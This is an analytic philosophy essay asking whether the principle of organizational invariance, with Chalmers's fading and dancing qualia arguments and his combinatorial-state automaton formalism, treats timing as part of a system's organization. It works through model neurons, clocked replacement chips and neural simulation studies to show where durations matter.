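# Does functional organization include timing? Durations, causal order and the principle of organizational invariance

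## What is organizational invariance, and how is it argued for?

The principle of organizational invariance, a thesis in the philosophy of mind, holds that the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts determines whether the system has conscious experiences and what they are like, whatever the parts are made of. Suppose engineers built a system of silicon chips whose parts affected one another exactly as the neurons in a living person's brain do. According to the principle, this system would see red and feel headaches just as that person does. Philosophers call such felt qualities of experience qualia. David Chalmers (1995) stated the principle in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* and defended it with two thought experiments in which chips gradually replace neurons.

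Processes in a brain also take time, and it often matters that two signals arrive close together. So the principle raises the question of whether a system's organization includes how long its processes last and when they occur relative to one another, or only which states cause which. Answering it requires knowing what Chalmers means by organization.

### Functional organization

Chalmers understands functional organization as the abstract pattern of causal interaction among a system's components, and perhaps between those components and the system's inputs and outputs. To specify one, a theorist gives:

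1. a number of abstract components;
2. a number of possible states for each component;
3. dependency relations, which are rules that fix each component's state from the earlier states of all the components together with the inputs, and that fix the outputs from earlier component states.

The specification leaves open what the components and their states are. Suppose an organization has two components, P and Q, each either on or off. P goes on if and only if an input has come in, and Q goes on if and only if P was on before. Two relays wired in a row would realize this organization. So would two people, if one raises a hand on hearing a bell and the other raises a hand on seeing the first hand up. In Chalmers's usage, a physical system realizes an organization when it divides into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, so that the causal dependencies among the parts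 match the rules.

Every system has many functional organizations, because it can be divided into components more or less finely. Chalmers remarks that the two hemispheres of a brain probably realize a simple two-component organization, but two brains could share that organization and differ in almost everything else. The principle therefore specifies a "fine enough grain", meaning one that determines a system's behavioral capacities and dispositions, or what it does and what it would do in other circumstances. For the brain, Chalmers thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough, though a coarser level might be too. If glial cells, the brain's supporting cells, turn out to play a real functional role, they also count as components.

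Behavior determines the level of detail at which to describe a system, but a duplicate must match the system's internal organization at that level. An enormous table pairing every possible history of inputs with the right response might behave just as a person does without having the same organization, because it would share none of the dependencies among the person's neurons. Theorists are still refining what a duplicate must preserve internally, as Kanai and Ma (2026) do in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*.

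Chalmers counts two systems as functional isomorphs if they share the same organization and are in corresponding states at the time in question. The second condition is needed because a person's sleeping twin might share that person's organization but certainly does not share the person's experiences. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, words this condition as corresponding states at corresponding times.

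### What the laws of nature allow

Opponents of the principle appeal to two kinds of case. In an absent qualia case, an isomorph of a conscious person has no experience. In an inverted qualia case, the isomorph has experiences of a different kind, such as blue where the person sees red. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to duplicate the functional organization of a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. John Searle made a similar point with water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons give rise to experience, even though they do.

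Chalmers claims that such cases are naturally impossible, meaning that the laws of the actual world rule them out. He does not deny that they are conceivable, or even logically possible. A coherent story about an unconscious isomorph does not show that one could exist here, just as a coherent description of a universe without relativity does not refute Einstein. He calls his position nonreductive functionalism. It holds that the right organization suffices for experience as a matter of natural law, but leaves open whether experience is anything over and above that organization. He says the arguments could not establish more than this because they assume that some biological systems are conscious, which is an empirical fact.

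The principle is also conditional. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers says only that if a silicon isomorph is possible, it will have the same sort of experiences as the original. Mogensen notes that the principle could therefore be true in a world where only neurons and their companion cells could realize a brain's organization. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, allows the same, while arguing that the functions of a brain severely limit what could perform them. A proof that no chip could keep time as a neuron does would therefore rule out silicon isomorphs of the brain without refuting the principle.

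### Fading qualia

Both of Chalmers's arguments are reductios. He supposes the principle false and tries to derive something very hard to believe.

Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, which Chalmers calls Robot, could lack experience altogether simply because of its material. One can construct a series of systems between the person and Robot, each only slightly different from the last. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. Transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that the neuron would have received into a digital signal, the chip computes on that signal, and the result goes back out in electrical and chemical form. Chalmers reasons that the organization of the whole stays the same as long as the chip has the right input-output function.

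In the second system, chips replace two neighboring neurons, and a digital connection can join the chips with no conversion between them. Later systems replace larger and larger patches of neurons, leaving biochemistry only at the edges of each patch, until no neurons remain. Every system in the series is connected to a body and has the same behavioral dispositions as the original person.

One possibility is that the systems in the middle of the series have rich experience up to some point, after which it suddenly disappears, so that replacing a single neuron removes all of it. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre. He says that in every fundamental law known so far, one magnitude depends continuously on another, and a law with a jump this large would be unlike any of them. The location of the jump, at half the neurons or a quarter, would also be arbitrary. One could even run the series in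 finer steps within a neuron, so that swapping a few molecules would end all experience.

The other possibility is that experience fades. Chalmers asks the reader to imagine the original person at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, shouting fans and a throbbing headache. Joe is a system about halfway along the series. He sees tepid pink instead of bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a mild twinge. But Joe is a functional isomorph of the original, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may complain about the noise. If judgment is a matter of functioning, he also judges that his experiences are vivid. Joe is therefore conscious but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, and he has no means of finding out.

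Chalmers thinks this is not credible. He assumes that a conscious, rational being whose thinking is working properly is not massively mistaken about its own experience. He offers this as an empirical regularity and addresses some apparent exceptions. Experience fades when a person falls asleep, but the person's functioning changes too. Patients with blindness denial believe they see when they probably do not, but the way they form beliefs is impaired. Joe, by hypothesis, reasons as well as the original.

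Searle imagined a different middle case, in which a patient going blind under silicon replacement wants to cry out but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. The patient knows they are going blind but cannot control what they say. Chalmers answers that the patient's horror and belief that they are blind must correspond to something in the system's processing. But the processing is the same as it was when the patient was thinking about basketball, so nothing in it could correspond to the new beliefs.

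If the premise holds, Joe's experiences are as bright as the original's, and so are Robot's. Chalmers acknowledges that this is not a proof, and that an opponent can accept Joe's predicament at some loss of plausibility. The premise generalizes from ordinary people, and no one has encountered a subject who is half silicon. Mogensen also argues that the two possibilities don't exhaust the options, because in the middle of the series it may be indeterminate whether there is any experience at all.

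### Dancing qualia

If the fading qualia argument succeeds, it shows that an isomorph of a conscious system has some experience, but not that the experience is of the same kind. If a person sees red and the isomorph sees blue, the systems in between might see intermediate colors. Unlike Joe, each of them would still experience the distinctions it claims to experience, at the intensity it claims.

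So Chalmers constructs a second reductio. He considers the points in the series at which chips have replaced 10 percent of the brain, 20 percent, and so on. Red and blue differ too much for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so two neighboring systems must have noticeably different experiences although they differ in at most a tenth of their make-up. For simplicity, we can suppose that the first, A, sees red and the second, B, sees blue. The only physical difference between them is one circuit, which is neural in A and silicon in B.

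Chalmers next imagines installing a copy of B's silicon circuit in A's head as a backup, next to the neural circuit that does the same job. Both circuits can receive the same incoming signals all the time, so that their states develop in parallel, but a switch determines which of them affects the rest of the brain. Before the switch is flipped, the backup plays no part in A's processing, and A sees red. Afterward, A is in effect B with an idle neural circuit attached, so A must see blue. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the apple on A's desk look red, then blue, then red again to A.

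A never notices any change, because the organization after each flip develops just as it would have without the flip. A is not disposed to exclaim or even to lose the thread of a conversation. The argument treats this as absurd because it assumes that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in experience. Chalmers supports this premise by pointing out that the molecules in everyone's neurons change from moment to moment while the neurons go on doing the same job. If such changes could alter experience unnoticed, anyone's qualia might be dancing right now, and no one would have grounds to deny it.

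The figure of one-tenth is a compromise. If the switch exchanged half the brain, one might say that it created a new person with no earlier experience to compare. Chalmers would accept exchanging up to 20 or 25 percent. Smaller exchanges would still allow a mild inversion between close shades, which the subject would not expect to notice. He regards this remaining possibility as uninteresting, and adds that color experience may depend on a small part of the visual cortex, which the switch could exchange all at once. He also makes an exception for isomorphs much faster or slower than the original, since their circuits could not simply be spliced in.

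Chalmers originally judged dancing qualia the stronger argument, against absent as well as inverted qualia. According to Mogensen, he has since come to prefer fading qualia. Chalmers predicts that if surgeons could ever perform the dancing qualia experiment, the subject would report a constant red and become more convinced of the principle. But the subject's functional organization guarantees that report whether or not the experienced color changes, so the experiment would support the principle less than one might hope. Schwitzgebel (2026) raises a similar objection to neural replacement arguments generally in *AI and Consciousness*.

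### Spikes, clocks and the missing duration

The argument for organizational invariance depends heavily on the idea of a chip with the same input-output function as a neuron. Much of a neuron's input and output consists of spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal to one another. Ions flowing through channels in the cell membrane carry a spike along the neuron, and at the far end it makes other neurons more or less likely to spike. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger input may trigger one sooner or trigger several, but it does not trigger a bigger one. What neurons convey by spikes therefore depends on which of them fire and when.

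*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a dispute over the so-called Neuron Doctrine, the view that spikes are the only brain activity needed to explain cognition. Critics think this view leaves out much that matters. If they are right, a replacement chip has to reproduce more than spikes.

Signal-processing machines are broadly either synchronous (clocked) or asynchronous (event-driven). In a synchronous system, like most computer chips, the parts update together at the ticks of a shared clock, each using the states the others had at the last tick. An asynchronous system has no shared clock, and its parts change when signals reach them. Brains are much closer to the asynchronous design because neurons share no clock. If two signals arrive at slightly different times between the same two ticks, a simple clocked part treats them as simultaneous, whereas an asynchronous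 part can respond to the first before the second arrives. Chalmers's chips compute on a digital signal, but he does not specify whether a clock drives them.

His definition does not seem to require him to. In the two-component organization above, Q turns on if P was on before. A pair of relays might do this in a few thousandths of a second, the two people with raised hands in about a second, and two people writing to each other by post in a week. All three pairs realize the same organization, because a specification consists of components, states and dependency relations, and none of these is a duration. The word "previous" in Chalmers's third clause specifies the order of states but not the time between them.

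A chip inside a living brain has much less freedom in its timing. Cao points out that behavior is partly a matter of timing, and that the function of many mental states depends on how fast they respond and on their coupling to other processes and to the environment. Schwitzgebel, drawing on Cao, adds that the speed of a neuron's signals depends on the lengths of its fibers and that small differences in timing can have large effects. If a chip produced every spike its neuron would have produced, but a tenth of a second late, some of the cells downstream would already have fired or missed the moment for firing. Their states would soon differ from those they would have had with the original neuron, and the person's behavior could change too. In the dancing qualia experiment, a backup circuit with that delay might well cause a difference the subject could notice when the switch flipped. Chalmers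 would presumably say that such a chip lacks the right input-output function, and he would have good reason, since the principle's grain must be fine enough to determine behavior. Yet the chip sends the right spikes in the right order, and its only fault is a delay, which the definition of functional organization does not mention.

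## Does the definition of functional organization mention time?

Chalmers's informal definition leaves it unclear whether a chip that sends its spikes late preserves a brain's organization. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012) gives a more exact account. Chalmers wrote it in 1993 and later published it almost unchanged, so it dates from the same period as the fading and dancing qualia arguments.

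### Causal topology

Chalmers uses "causal topology" to mean a system's abstract causal organization, which is the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the connections between them work. He compares it to the topology of a network, which consists of the links between points, however long or crooked the links are. A causal topology is dynamic, because it concerns how the states of some parts change the states of others. Like functional organization, it can be described at several levels of detail.

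Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves causal topology. Flying is not one, because an airplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air. Neither is digestion, because metal parts could reproduce the causal pattern of a stomach without breaking down any food. He argues that most mental properties are organizational invariants, except those that depend partly on the environment, such as knowledge, since people stop knowing something if they move to a place where it is false.

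He lists the kinds of change that preserve causal topology:

1. moving the system in space;
2. stretching, distorting, expanding or contracting it;
3. replacing small enough parts with others that perform the same local function, such as a neuron with a chip that has the same inputs and outputs;
4. replacing the links between parts with others that keep the same pattern of dependencies, such as a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one;
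5. any other change that leaves the pattern of interaction among the parts as it was.

Running the system faster or slower is not on the list, though the last item would cover it if speed is not part of the pattern of interaction. Two of the listed changes would normally affect timing, since signals take longer to cross a stretched system and an electrical link usually acts faster than a mechanical one. Chalmers does not require anything to compensate for these effects, which suggests that he did not think durations were part of causal topology. But the last item is also a general test, and presumably the other changes preserve causal topology only if they pass it. If stretching a brain delayed its signals enough to change which neurons fired, it would be odd to say that the pattern of interaction had stayed the same.

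### The combinatorial-state automaton

Causal topology is an informal notion, which Chalmers formalizes with an abstract machine. The simplest machine of this kind is a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed set of overall states and a rule for each combination of state and input that gives the next state and the output. For example, a locked turnstile unlocks when someone inserts a coin, and an unlocked one locks again when someone pushes through.

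The state of a turnstile is a single label with no internal structure. In a combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, the state is a list of part-states. A rule for each part gives its next state as a function of the whole old list and the input. The two-component organization from the previous section is a small CSA with the state [P, Q]. P is on next if there is an input now, and Q is on next if P is on now. If a single input arrives while both parts are off, the state goes from [off, off] to [on, off], then to [off, on], then back to [off, off].

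Chalmers also gives a condition for when a physical system implements a CSA. It must be possible to divide the system's internal state into components, each of which would naturally be a distinct physical region, and to map the physical states of these components to the part-states of the CSA, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs. For every rule of the CSA, being in a physical state and receiving an input that map to the rule's old list and input must reliably cause the system to enter a state and produce an output that map to the rule's new list and output.

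The condition covers every combination of part-states, including those that never occur. A CSA with 1,000 parts and 10 states for each has 10^1000 possible lists, so a physical system has to satisfy at least that many constraints. Chalmers uses this to answer Searle's claim that the molecules in a wall could count as running a word processor under a suitable interpretation, because hardly any arrangement of matter would satisfy so many constraints.

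Chalmers calls the CSA a "perfect formalization" of causal topology. A CSA specifies a division into parts, a set of states for each part and a pattern of interaction among those states, and he thinks causal topology consists of exactly these things. If he is right, we can find out whether causal topology includes timing by checking whether a CSA specifies it.

### Steps without lengths

The rules of a CSA, like the informal definition, specify which state comes next but not how soon. The implementation condition adds only that one state must reliably cause another. Successive steps can take different amounts of time. A pair of relays that took a thousandth of a second to make its first transition and an hour to make its second would still implement the CSA with parts P and Q.

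Chalmers's dispute with the philosopher Hilary Putnam fits this interpretation. Putnam argued that any ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. He divided the rock's physical states from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals and labeled them A and B in alternation, so that the rock went through the sequence ABABABA. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers objected that the rock's transitions were not reliable, since a slight disturbance from outside could have put it in a different state, and that Putnam had said nothing about states of the automaton that the rock never reached. Neither objection concerned the choice of one minute per state.

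Chalmers then repaired Putnam's argument by adding a clock to the system, which he defined as a subsystem that reliably passes through a sequence of states. The clock doesn't have to tick at equal intervals, and he suggested that patterns of radioactive decay might provide one. He also assumed for simplicity that time is discrete, adding that nothing would depend on it. That seems right for a dispute about whether rocks implement automata, but the assumption may matter when the system is a brain.

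We can't infer much about duration from the number of steps either. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, points out that a CSA can perform any computation in a single step. Each part's new state may depend in any way on the previous states of all the parts, so one could write rules that go directly from the digits of two long numbers to the digits of their sum. Brown concludes that the CSA is not a computational model in the usual sense. If a CSA models a brain neuron by neuron, its rules are more constrained because they must match the brain's actual dependencies, but the theorist still decides how much of the brain's activity counts as one step. Chalmers notes a similar choice for Turing machines, where writing a symbol and moving the head could count as one transition or two, and thinks little depends on it.

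Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, argues that cognitive science needs the durations missing from the definition. Psychologists often test hypotheses about mental processes by measuring reaction times. In experiments on mental rotation, for example, people judge whether two drawings show the same object, and they take longer when the angle between the drawings is larger. This is evidence that they rotate a mental image only if that hypothesis has consequences for how long the process takes. Two machines can compute the same function, one serially and the other in parallel, and a description of the function alone does not distinguish them.

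Miłkowski accepts Chalmers's view that implementation is a matter of causal structure, but thinks that a CSA captures too little of that structure. He argues that a more flexible formalism would not solve the problem, because abstract models of computation leave out whatever determines the speed of the hardware. He proposes that a system implements the complete causal structure of a mechanism, including its dynamics. Miłkowski (2014) later called the extra information an "instantiation blueprint", a specification of the mechanism that has to accompany most formal models.

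Chalmers replied in *The Varieties of Computation* (2012), where he granted that a CSA specification does not fully determine a system's spatiotemporal characteristics, so systems that differ in size, shape and speed can satisfy the same specification. This concession does little to weaken his view of how to explain behavior, because he had already said that explanations may draw on details of implementation as well as on computation. A psychologist can therefore add speeds to a CSA description when they are needed.

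The concession matters much more for organizational invariance. If the CSA is a perfect formalization of causal topology, and a CSA leaves spatiotemporal characteristics open, then so does causal topology. Two systems with very different timing could share a causal topology, and the principle would imply that they have the same experiences. Anyone who finds this hard to believe could reject the principle or deny that the CSA captures all of a system's organization. Alternatively, the timing differences that matter may already appear in a CSA as differences in its part-states.

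### "Previous" without a shared clock

The CSA also assumes that its parts go through their states in a shared sequence of steps, because its rules take one complete list of part-states to the next. In a clocked system, the ticks provide that sequence, but in an asynchronous system nothing lines up the parts' changes.

Suppose that parts A and B both send signals to part C, and that A's signals take 2 milliseconds to arrive while B's take 10. What C does at a given moment then depends on A's state 2 milliseconds earlier and B's state 10 milliseconds earlier. If A and B have been changing, there may be no single moment at which both were in those states. The phrase "previous states of all components" in Chalmers's informal definition therefore does not pick out a single list of states in this case.

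A theorist can avoid this problem by counting the connections as parts too. A signal travelling from B to C is then a state of the connection between them, and C's next state depends only on what has reached C's end of each connection. Chalmers allows us to divide a system into parts in many ways, so this seems legitimate. But the theorist also has to choose time steps short enough to separate any two changes whose order matters, and assign every part a state at every step, even if nothing is happening there. These steps belong to the description, because no event in the system corresponds to the move from one step to the next.

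Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argues that such translations lose information. Even if a CSA can match the input-output behavior of any other kind of machine, he denies that it can always capture, without distortion, how the machine gets from input to output. He thinks a CSA distorts, among other things, what can happen synchronously, and he adds that formalisms differ in how they handle clocking. His examples include MOSAIC, Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato's model of how the brain controls movement, which is fully asynchronous and relies on differential equations.

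Sprevak grants that a physical system that fits MOSAIC could also satisfy some CSA. He compares the two descriptions to a quantum mechanical and a molecular description of the same cat, which can both be true but differ in content. I think this comparison captures the difficulty for organizational invariance. We need to know which true description of the brain another system must share to have the same experiences, not only that the brain satisfies some CSA. A description with steps is stricter in some ways and looser in others than one without them.

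Chalmers did consider dropping the steps. In reply to the objection that cognition may depend on continuous quantities, he first allowed part-states to take real-number values while still changing in steps. If cognition is also continuous in time, he wrote, the step rules can be replaced with differential equations, which give each quantity's rate of change at every moment. He described the result as similar in kind to the original framework, with the states and steps "smoothed out". He did not think going this far was necessary, partly because he expected noise in the brain to make very fine differences irrelevant.

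The two versions of the framework differ on timing, however. A CSA gives the order of states, while differential equations also give the rates at which quantities change relative to one another, and so determine which of two processes finishes first. Miłkowski doubts that extending the framework to differential equations would work, because he knows of no general model of analog computation that is also universal, meaning able to carry out any computation of its kind. This objection seems less serious for organizational invariance than for a theory of computation, since describing the organization of one brain does not require a universal machine. He also objects that the equations only redescribe the system, but the same is true of the CSA.

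### Four readings of "same organization"

There are at least four things that "same organization" could require of a duplicate's timing, each stricter than the last.

**Causal order only.** On the loosest reading, the duplicate must match which events can influence which. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation of this kind in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), which concerns networks of computers that have no common clock. Event *a* happened before event *b* if:

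- both occur in the same process, such as a program running on one computer, and *a* comes first;
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt; or
- a chain of such links leads from *a* to *b*.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other, which means that neither could have influenced the other. We can apply this to a brain by treating each neuron as a process and each spike as a message. Delays can then vary freely, as long as the events at each neuron stay in the same order.

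**Order plus shared steps** is the reading that corresponds to the CSA. The duplicate must match both the causal order of events and which events fall in the same step. Lamport showed how to number the events in a clockless system so that a cause always has a lower number than its effects, but many numberings fit the same causal order. If *a* happened before *b* and *c* is concurrent with both, *c* could share a step with either. The difference can affect what a system does. Suppose two parts are each on for just one step, and a third turns on only if both were on at the previous step. Whether the first two share a step then decides whether the third turns on.

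If functional organization includes relative durations, a duplicate must preserve the ratios between the lengths of all processes, including the gaps between events. A time-scaled copy, in which everything runs slower by the same factor, meets this requirement.

On the strictest reading of the definition, each process in the duplicate must also take the same number of seconds as in the original, which rules out copies that run uniformly faster or slower.

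In *A Theory of Timed Automata* (1994), Rajeev Alur and David Dill represented durations by adding clocks to the finite-state automaton. Clocks are variables that all increase at the same rate as time passes. A transition can reset a clock to zero, and it can depend on how a clock compares with a constant. For example, a turnstile that locks again if nobody pushes through within 10 seconds needs one clock, which the coin resets. Alur and Dill proved that multiplying every constant in such an automaton by the same factor yields one that accepts the same sequences of events, with all of their times multiplied by that factor. Counting the constants in seconds as part of the organization therefore gives the absolute reading, while treating automata whose constants differ only by a common factor as the same gives the relative one.

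| Reading | What a duplicate must match | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal order only | Which events can influence which | Any delay that leaves the order of influence intact |
| Order plus shared steps | Also which events fall in the same step | The length of each step |
| Relative durations | Also the ratios between the lengths of processes | The overall speed |
| Absolute durations | Also lengths in seconds | No aspect of timing |

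Taken literally, the CSA puts Chalmers in the second row. His remarks on dancing qualia also indicate that he would reject the last row. He describes some isomorphs as much faster or slower than the original, which would be impossible if functional organization included absolute durations.

### Two inputs to one neuron

A simple model neuron, of the type neuroscientists call leaky integrate-and-fire, shows what the looser readings leave out. Its internal level starts at zero. Each input adds 0.6, and the neuron fires if the level reaches 1. Between inputs the level decays exponentially with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so it falls to about 37 percent of its value every 20 milliseconds.

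One input is not enough to make the neuron fire. Suppose that two inputs arrive, separated by a gap of *g* milliseconds. Just after the second one, the level is

0.6 × e^(−g/20) + 0.6.

If the inputs are 5 milliseconds apart, the level reaches 1.07 and the neuron fires, but if they are 15 milliseconds apart, the level reaches only 0.88 and the neuron does not fire. The neuron fires if at least 0.4 of the level from the first input remains when the second arrives, so the longest gap at which it fires is 20 × ln 1.5, or about 8.1 milliseconds.

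In both cases the first input came before the second, so their causal order is the same even though the outcomes differ. A duplicate that only had to preserve the order of arriving spikes could let a 5-millisecond gap grow to 15, and its neuron would no longer fire. Chalmers wants a level of organization fine enough to determine behavior, and the order of spikes alone does not determine it.

He doesn't need to add durations to his definition to handle this case, because he can count the decaying level as a part-state. When the second input arrives after 5 milliseconds, the level is 0.47. After 15 milliseconds it is 0.28. The neuron's response follows from a rule that mentions no durations: if an input arrives when the level is at least 0.4, fire, and otherwise add 0.6 to the level. A second rule covers the decay. With steps of one millisecond, the level at each step is about 0.951 times the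 previous level, plus whatever the inputs add. (Gaps that are not a whole number of milliseconds require some rounding, which matters when a clocked chip does the work.) In a continuous version, a differential equation replaces the second rule, and the level falls at a rate of one-twentieth of its current value per millisecond.

The timing of the inputs affects the neuron only through the level, which is a better record of past inputs than the time since the last one. After two inputs 15 milliseconds apart, the level is 0.88, and a third input will make the neuron fire if it comes within about 15.8 milliseconds rather than 8.1. A timed automaton with a single clock, reset by each input and compared with 8.1 milliseconds, would handle the first two inputs correctly but would fail to fire if the third came between 8.1 and 15.8 milliseconds after the second.

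On the same treatment, the chip that sends its spikes a tenth of a second late does not preserve the organization. If the rest of the brain goes through its states in steps of a millisecond, the chip responds a hundred steps after the neuron would have. It therefore follows a different rule, and the levels in the cells that receive its spikes soon differ from what they would have been.

Causal order can distinguish the two cases if we count the moment when the level drops below 0.4 as an event. The second input arrives before this event if the inputs are 5 milliseconds apart, and after it if they are 15 milliseconds apart. But causal order alone is not enough, because an organization also has to determine what would happen in other circumstances. If a specification included only the facts that the level eventually drops and that the second signal eventually arrives, either could come first,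 and the specification would not determine whether the neuron fires. It also has to fix how fast the level decays compared with how long the signal takes to arrive. An organization that determines behavior must therefore include relative durations, at least where they decide which of two processes finishes first.

This also affects the changes, such as stretching, that Chalmers says preserve causal topology. Suppose two cells fire at the same moment, and their signals reach our neuron after 5 and 10 milliseconds, close enough together to make it fire. Now suppose we stretch the system to twice its length, while the signal speed and the decay rate of the level stay the same. The signals then arrive after 10 and 20 milliseconds, the level reaches only 0.96, and the neuron does not fire. Stretching has changed what causes what, so it can preserve the causal topology of a system like this only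 within limits, or if something else compensates for the longer delays.

The CSA does not fix absolute durations. Doubling the time constant to 40 milliseconds and the gaps to 10 and 30 milliseconds again gives levels of 1.07 and 0.88 after the second input, and it doubles the longest gap that works to about 16.2 milliseconds. The slower neuron goes through the same levels in the same order and gives the same responses. If each step of the CSA now stands for two milliseconds, the decay factor per step is still 0.951, so one CSA describes both neurons.

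Differential equations complicate this slightly. The equations for the two neurons contain different constants, 20 and 40, when we measure time in milliseconds, but they become identical when we measure it in multiples of each neuron's own time constant. Chalmers does not specify whether a system that implements the equations may run on a different time scale, so the continuous version of his framework could fit either the relative or the absolute reading. The relative reading is closer to his view, because he allows isomorphs that run at other speeds.

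The outcomes stay the same only if the inputs slow down along with the neuron. If we double the time constant but leave the inputs 15 milliseconds apart, the level reaches 1.01, and the neuron fires where the original did not. The same would happen to a brain running at half speed if its eyes and ears still received signals at the ordinary rate. It would follow the same rules as the original but take half as many steps between inputs. Its states would soon stop corresponding to those of the original, so Chalmers would no longer count the two as isomorphs.

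## Can a clocked chip do exactly what a neuron does?

A chip that replaces one neuron in a living brain must send its signals at the same times the neuron would have, because the cells around it keep their ordinary speed. Whether Chalmers's replacement experiments could happen depends on how closely a chip can match that timing.

The chip that Chalmers imagines computes on a digital signal, with transducers linking it to the living cells. He requires it to have the right input-output function but doesn't spell out what that involves. For a neuron that communicates by spikes, the chip has to get at least four things right:

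1. when each input arrives;
2. how quickly the effect of each input decays;
3. how long the cell takes to respond;
4. when the output reaches other cells.

A neuron needs time to build up to a spike, and the spike needs time to travel along a fiber to other cells. A chip that replaces the whole cell, including the fiber, can use this time to compute. Electrical signals cross a wire much faster than spikes cross a fiber, so the chip would often finish early and have to delay its output. Mistakes about when inputs arrived are harder to fix, because no later computation can recover what the transducers failed to record.

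### Putting the two-input neuron on a clock

The model neuron from the previous section fires if its decaying level reaches 1, which takes two inputs within about 8.1 milliseconds of each other. Suppose a chip follows the same rule but has a clock that ticks every 10 milliseconds. In the simplest design, the chip treats every input that arrives between two ticks as arriving at the later tick.

Inputs at 9 and 11 milliseconds are 2 milliseconds apart, so the neuron's level would reach 0.6 × e^(−2/20) + 0.6 = 1.14, and it would fire. But the chip ticks at 10 milliseconds, between the two inputs, so it counts them as arriving at 10 and 20. Its level reaches only 0.6 × e^(−10/20) + 0.6 = 0.96, and it does not fire.

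The clock can also make the chip fire when the neuron would not. Inputs at 1 and 9.5 milliseconds would bring the neuron's level to 0.99, which is too low for it to fire. Both arrive before the same tick, so the chip treats them as simultaneous, computes a level of 1.2 and fires.

Shorter ticks narrow the range of gaps that the chip can get wrong. With ticks of 1 millisecond, the chip counts a gap of 8.4 milliseconds as either 8 or 9, depending on where the ticks fall. It fires if it counts 8, because the level then just exceeds 1, and stays silent if it counts 9. It never counts a gap shorter than 8 milliseconds as more than 8, or a gap longer than 9 as less than 9, so it can go wrong only when the gap is between 8 and 9 milliseconds.

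The band of gaps that can cause errors is always one tick wide. The table gives this band for several tick lengths. It also gives the share of input pairs that would get the wrong response if all gaps from 0 to 50 milliseconds were equally common and the ticks had no relation to the inputs.

| Length of a tick | Gaps that can cause an error | Share of pairs with the wrong response |
|---|---|---|
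| 10 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 7 percent |
| 1 ms | 8 to 9 ms | 0.8 percent |
| 0.1 ms | 8.1 to 8.2 ms | 0.08 percent |
| 0.01 ms | 8.10 to 8.11 ms | 0.009 percent |

Shortening the chip's tick makes errors proportionally rarer, but no tick is short enough to eliminate them. Errors would remain even if the neuron's limit were an exact multiple of the tick, because the chip could still round a slightly longer gap down to the limit.

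Rounding can also erase the order of events. Suppose a neuron's level is 0.5 when an ordinary input raises it to 1.1, and half a millisecond later an inhibitory input lowers it by 0.6. The neuron fires before the inhibitory input arrives. If both inputs arrive between the same two ticks, a chip that adds them together gets 0.5 and does not fire.

Even when the chip responds correctly, its spike may come too late. With 10-millisecond ticks, inputs at 11 and 13 milliseconds both count as arriving at 20, so the chip fires at 20 milliseconds instead of 13. Suppose a second neuron of the same type receives this spike and also an input from elsewhere at 11 milliseconds. If we ignore travel time, the original neuron's spike would have come 2 milliseconds after that input and made the second neuron fire. The chip's spike comes 9 milliseconds after it, so the second neuron stays silent.

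A better design would record the arrival time of each input separately from the ticks at which the chip updates its level. For example, a chip that updates once per millisecond could time arrivals to the nearest microsecond. It could then calculate how much the level decayed between inputs, process them in order, and shorten the delay on its output wire to make up for time lost waiting for the tick. The band of error would be a microsecond wide instead of a millisecond. Some error would remain because a digital timer also has a smallest unit and the chip must round the level to a limited number of digits.

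The clock's errors might resemble the noise in real neurons, but a shared clock can also introduce coincidences that the original tissue did not have. When the ticks have no relation to the inputs, the chip with 1-millisecond ticks always fires if its two inputs are 8 milliseconds apart, fires half the time at 8.5, and never fires at 9. A noisy neuron might behave similarly. But if two chips share a clock and receive the same pair of inputs, they make the same error at the same time, whereas two neurons with separate sources of noise often would not.

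### Time grids in simulated networks

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they simulate networks of neurons, usually by advancing every cell in time steps of equal length. If a steady input pushes a cell past its threshold midway through a step, a simple program records the spike at the end of the step, so the cell starts its next cycle late.

In *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998) studied large networks of cells like our model neuron and found that standard methods needed very small time steps to reproduce how the cells synchronized. This makes sense because synchrony depends on small differences in firing times, which a coarse grid erases or exaggerates. They proposed a simple correction that estimates when within the step the level crossed the threshold.

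Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) took the idea further in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*. Their programs still moved the whole network forward in regular steps, but let spikes occur partway through a step. They relied on the minimum time a spike takes to reach another cell. If the steps are shorter than that minimum, no cell can affect another within a step, so the program can compute each cell separately. A replacement chip could use this delay in the same way.

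These studies compare simulations with more accurate solutions of the same equations, so they can isolate the error that comes from the grid. They can't show whether the equations describe a living neuron well enough, or whether errors of that size would change a brain's behavior.

### Computed currents in living cells

Since the early 1990s, electrophysiologists have used a technique called the dynamic clamp to connect computers to living neurons. An electrode measures the voltage across a cell's membrane, and a computer calculates the current that simulated ion channels would pass at that voltage. The equipment injects this current into the cell, which changes the voltage, and the cycle repeats. The dynamic clamp follows the same steps as Chalmers's chip, but it usually simulates a few ion channels or a synapse instead of an entire neuron, and its output is only electrical.

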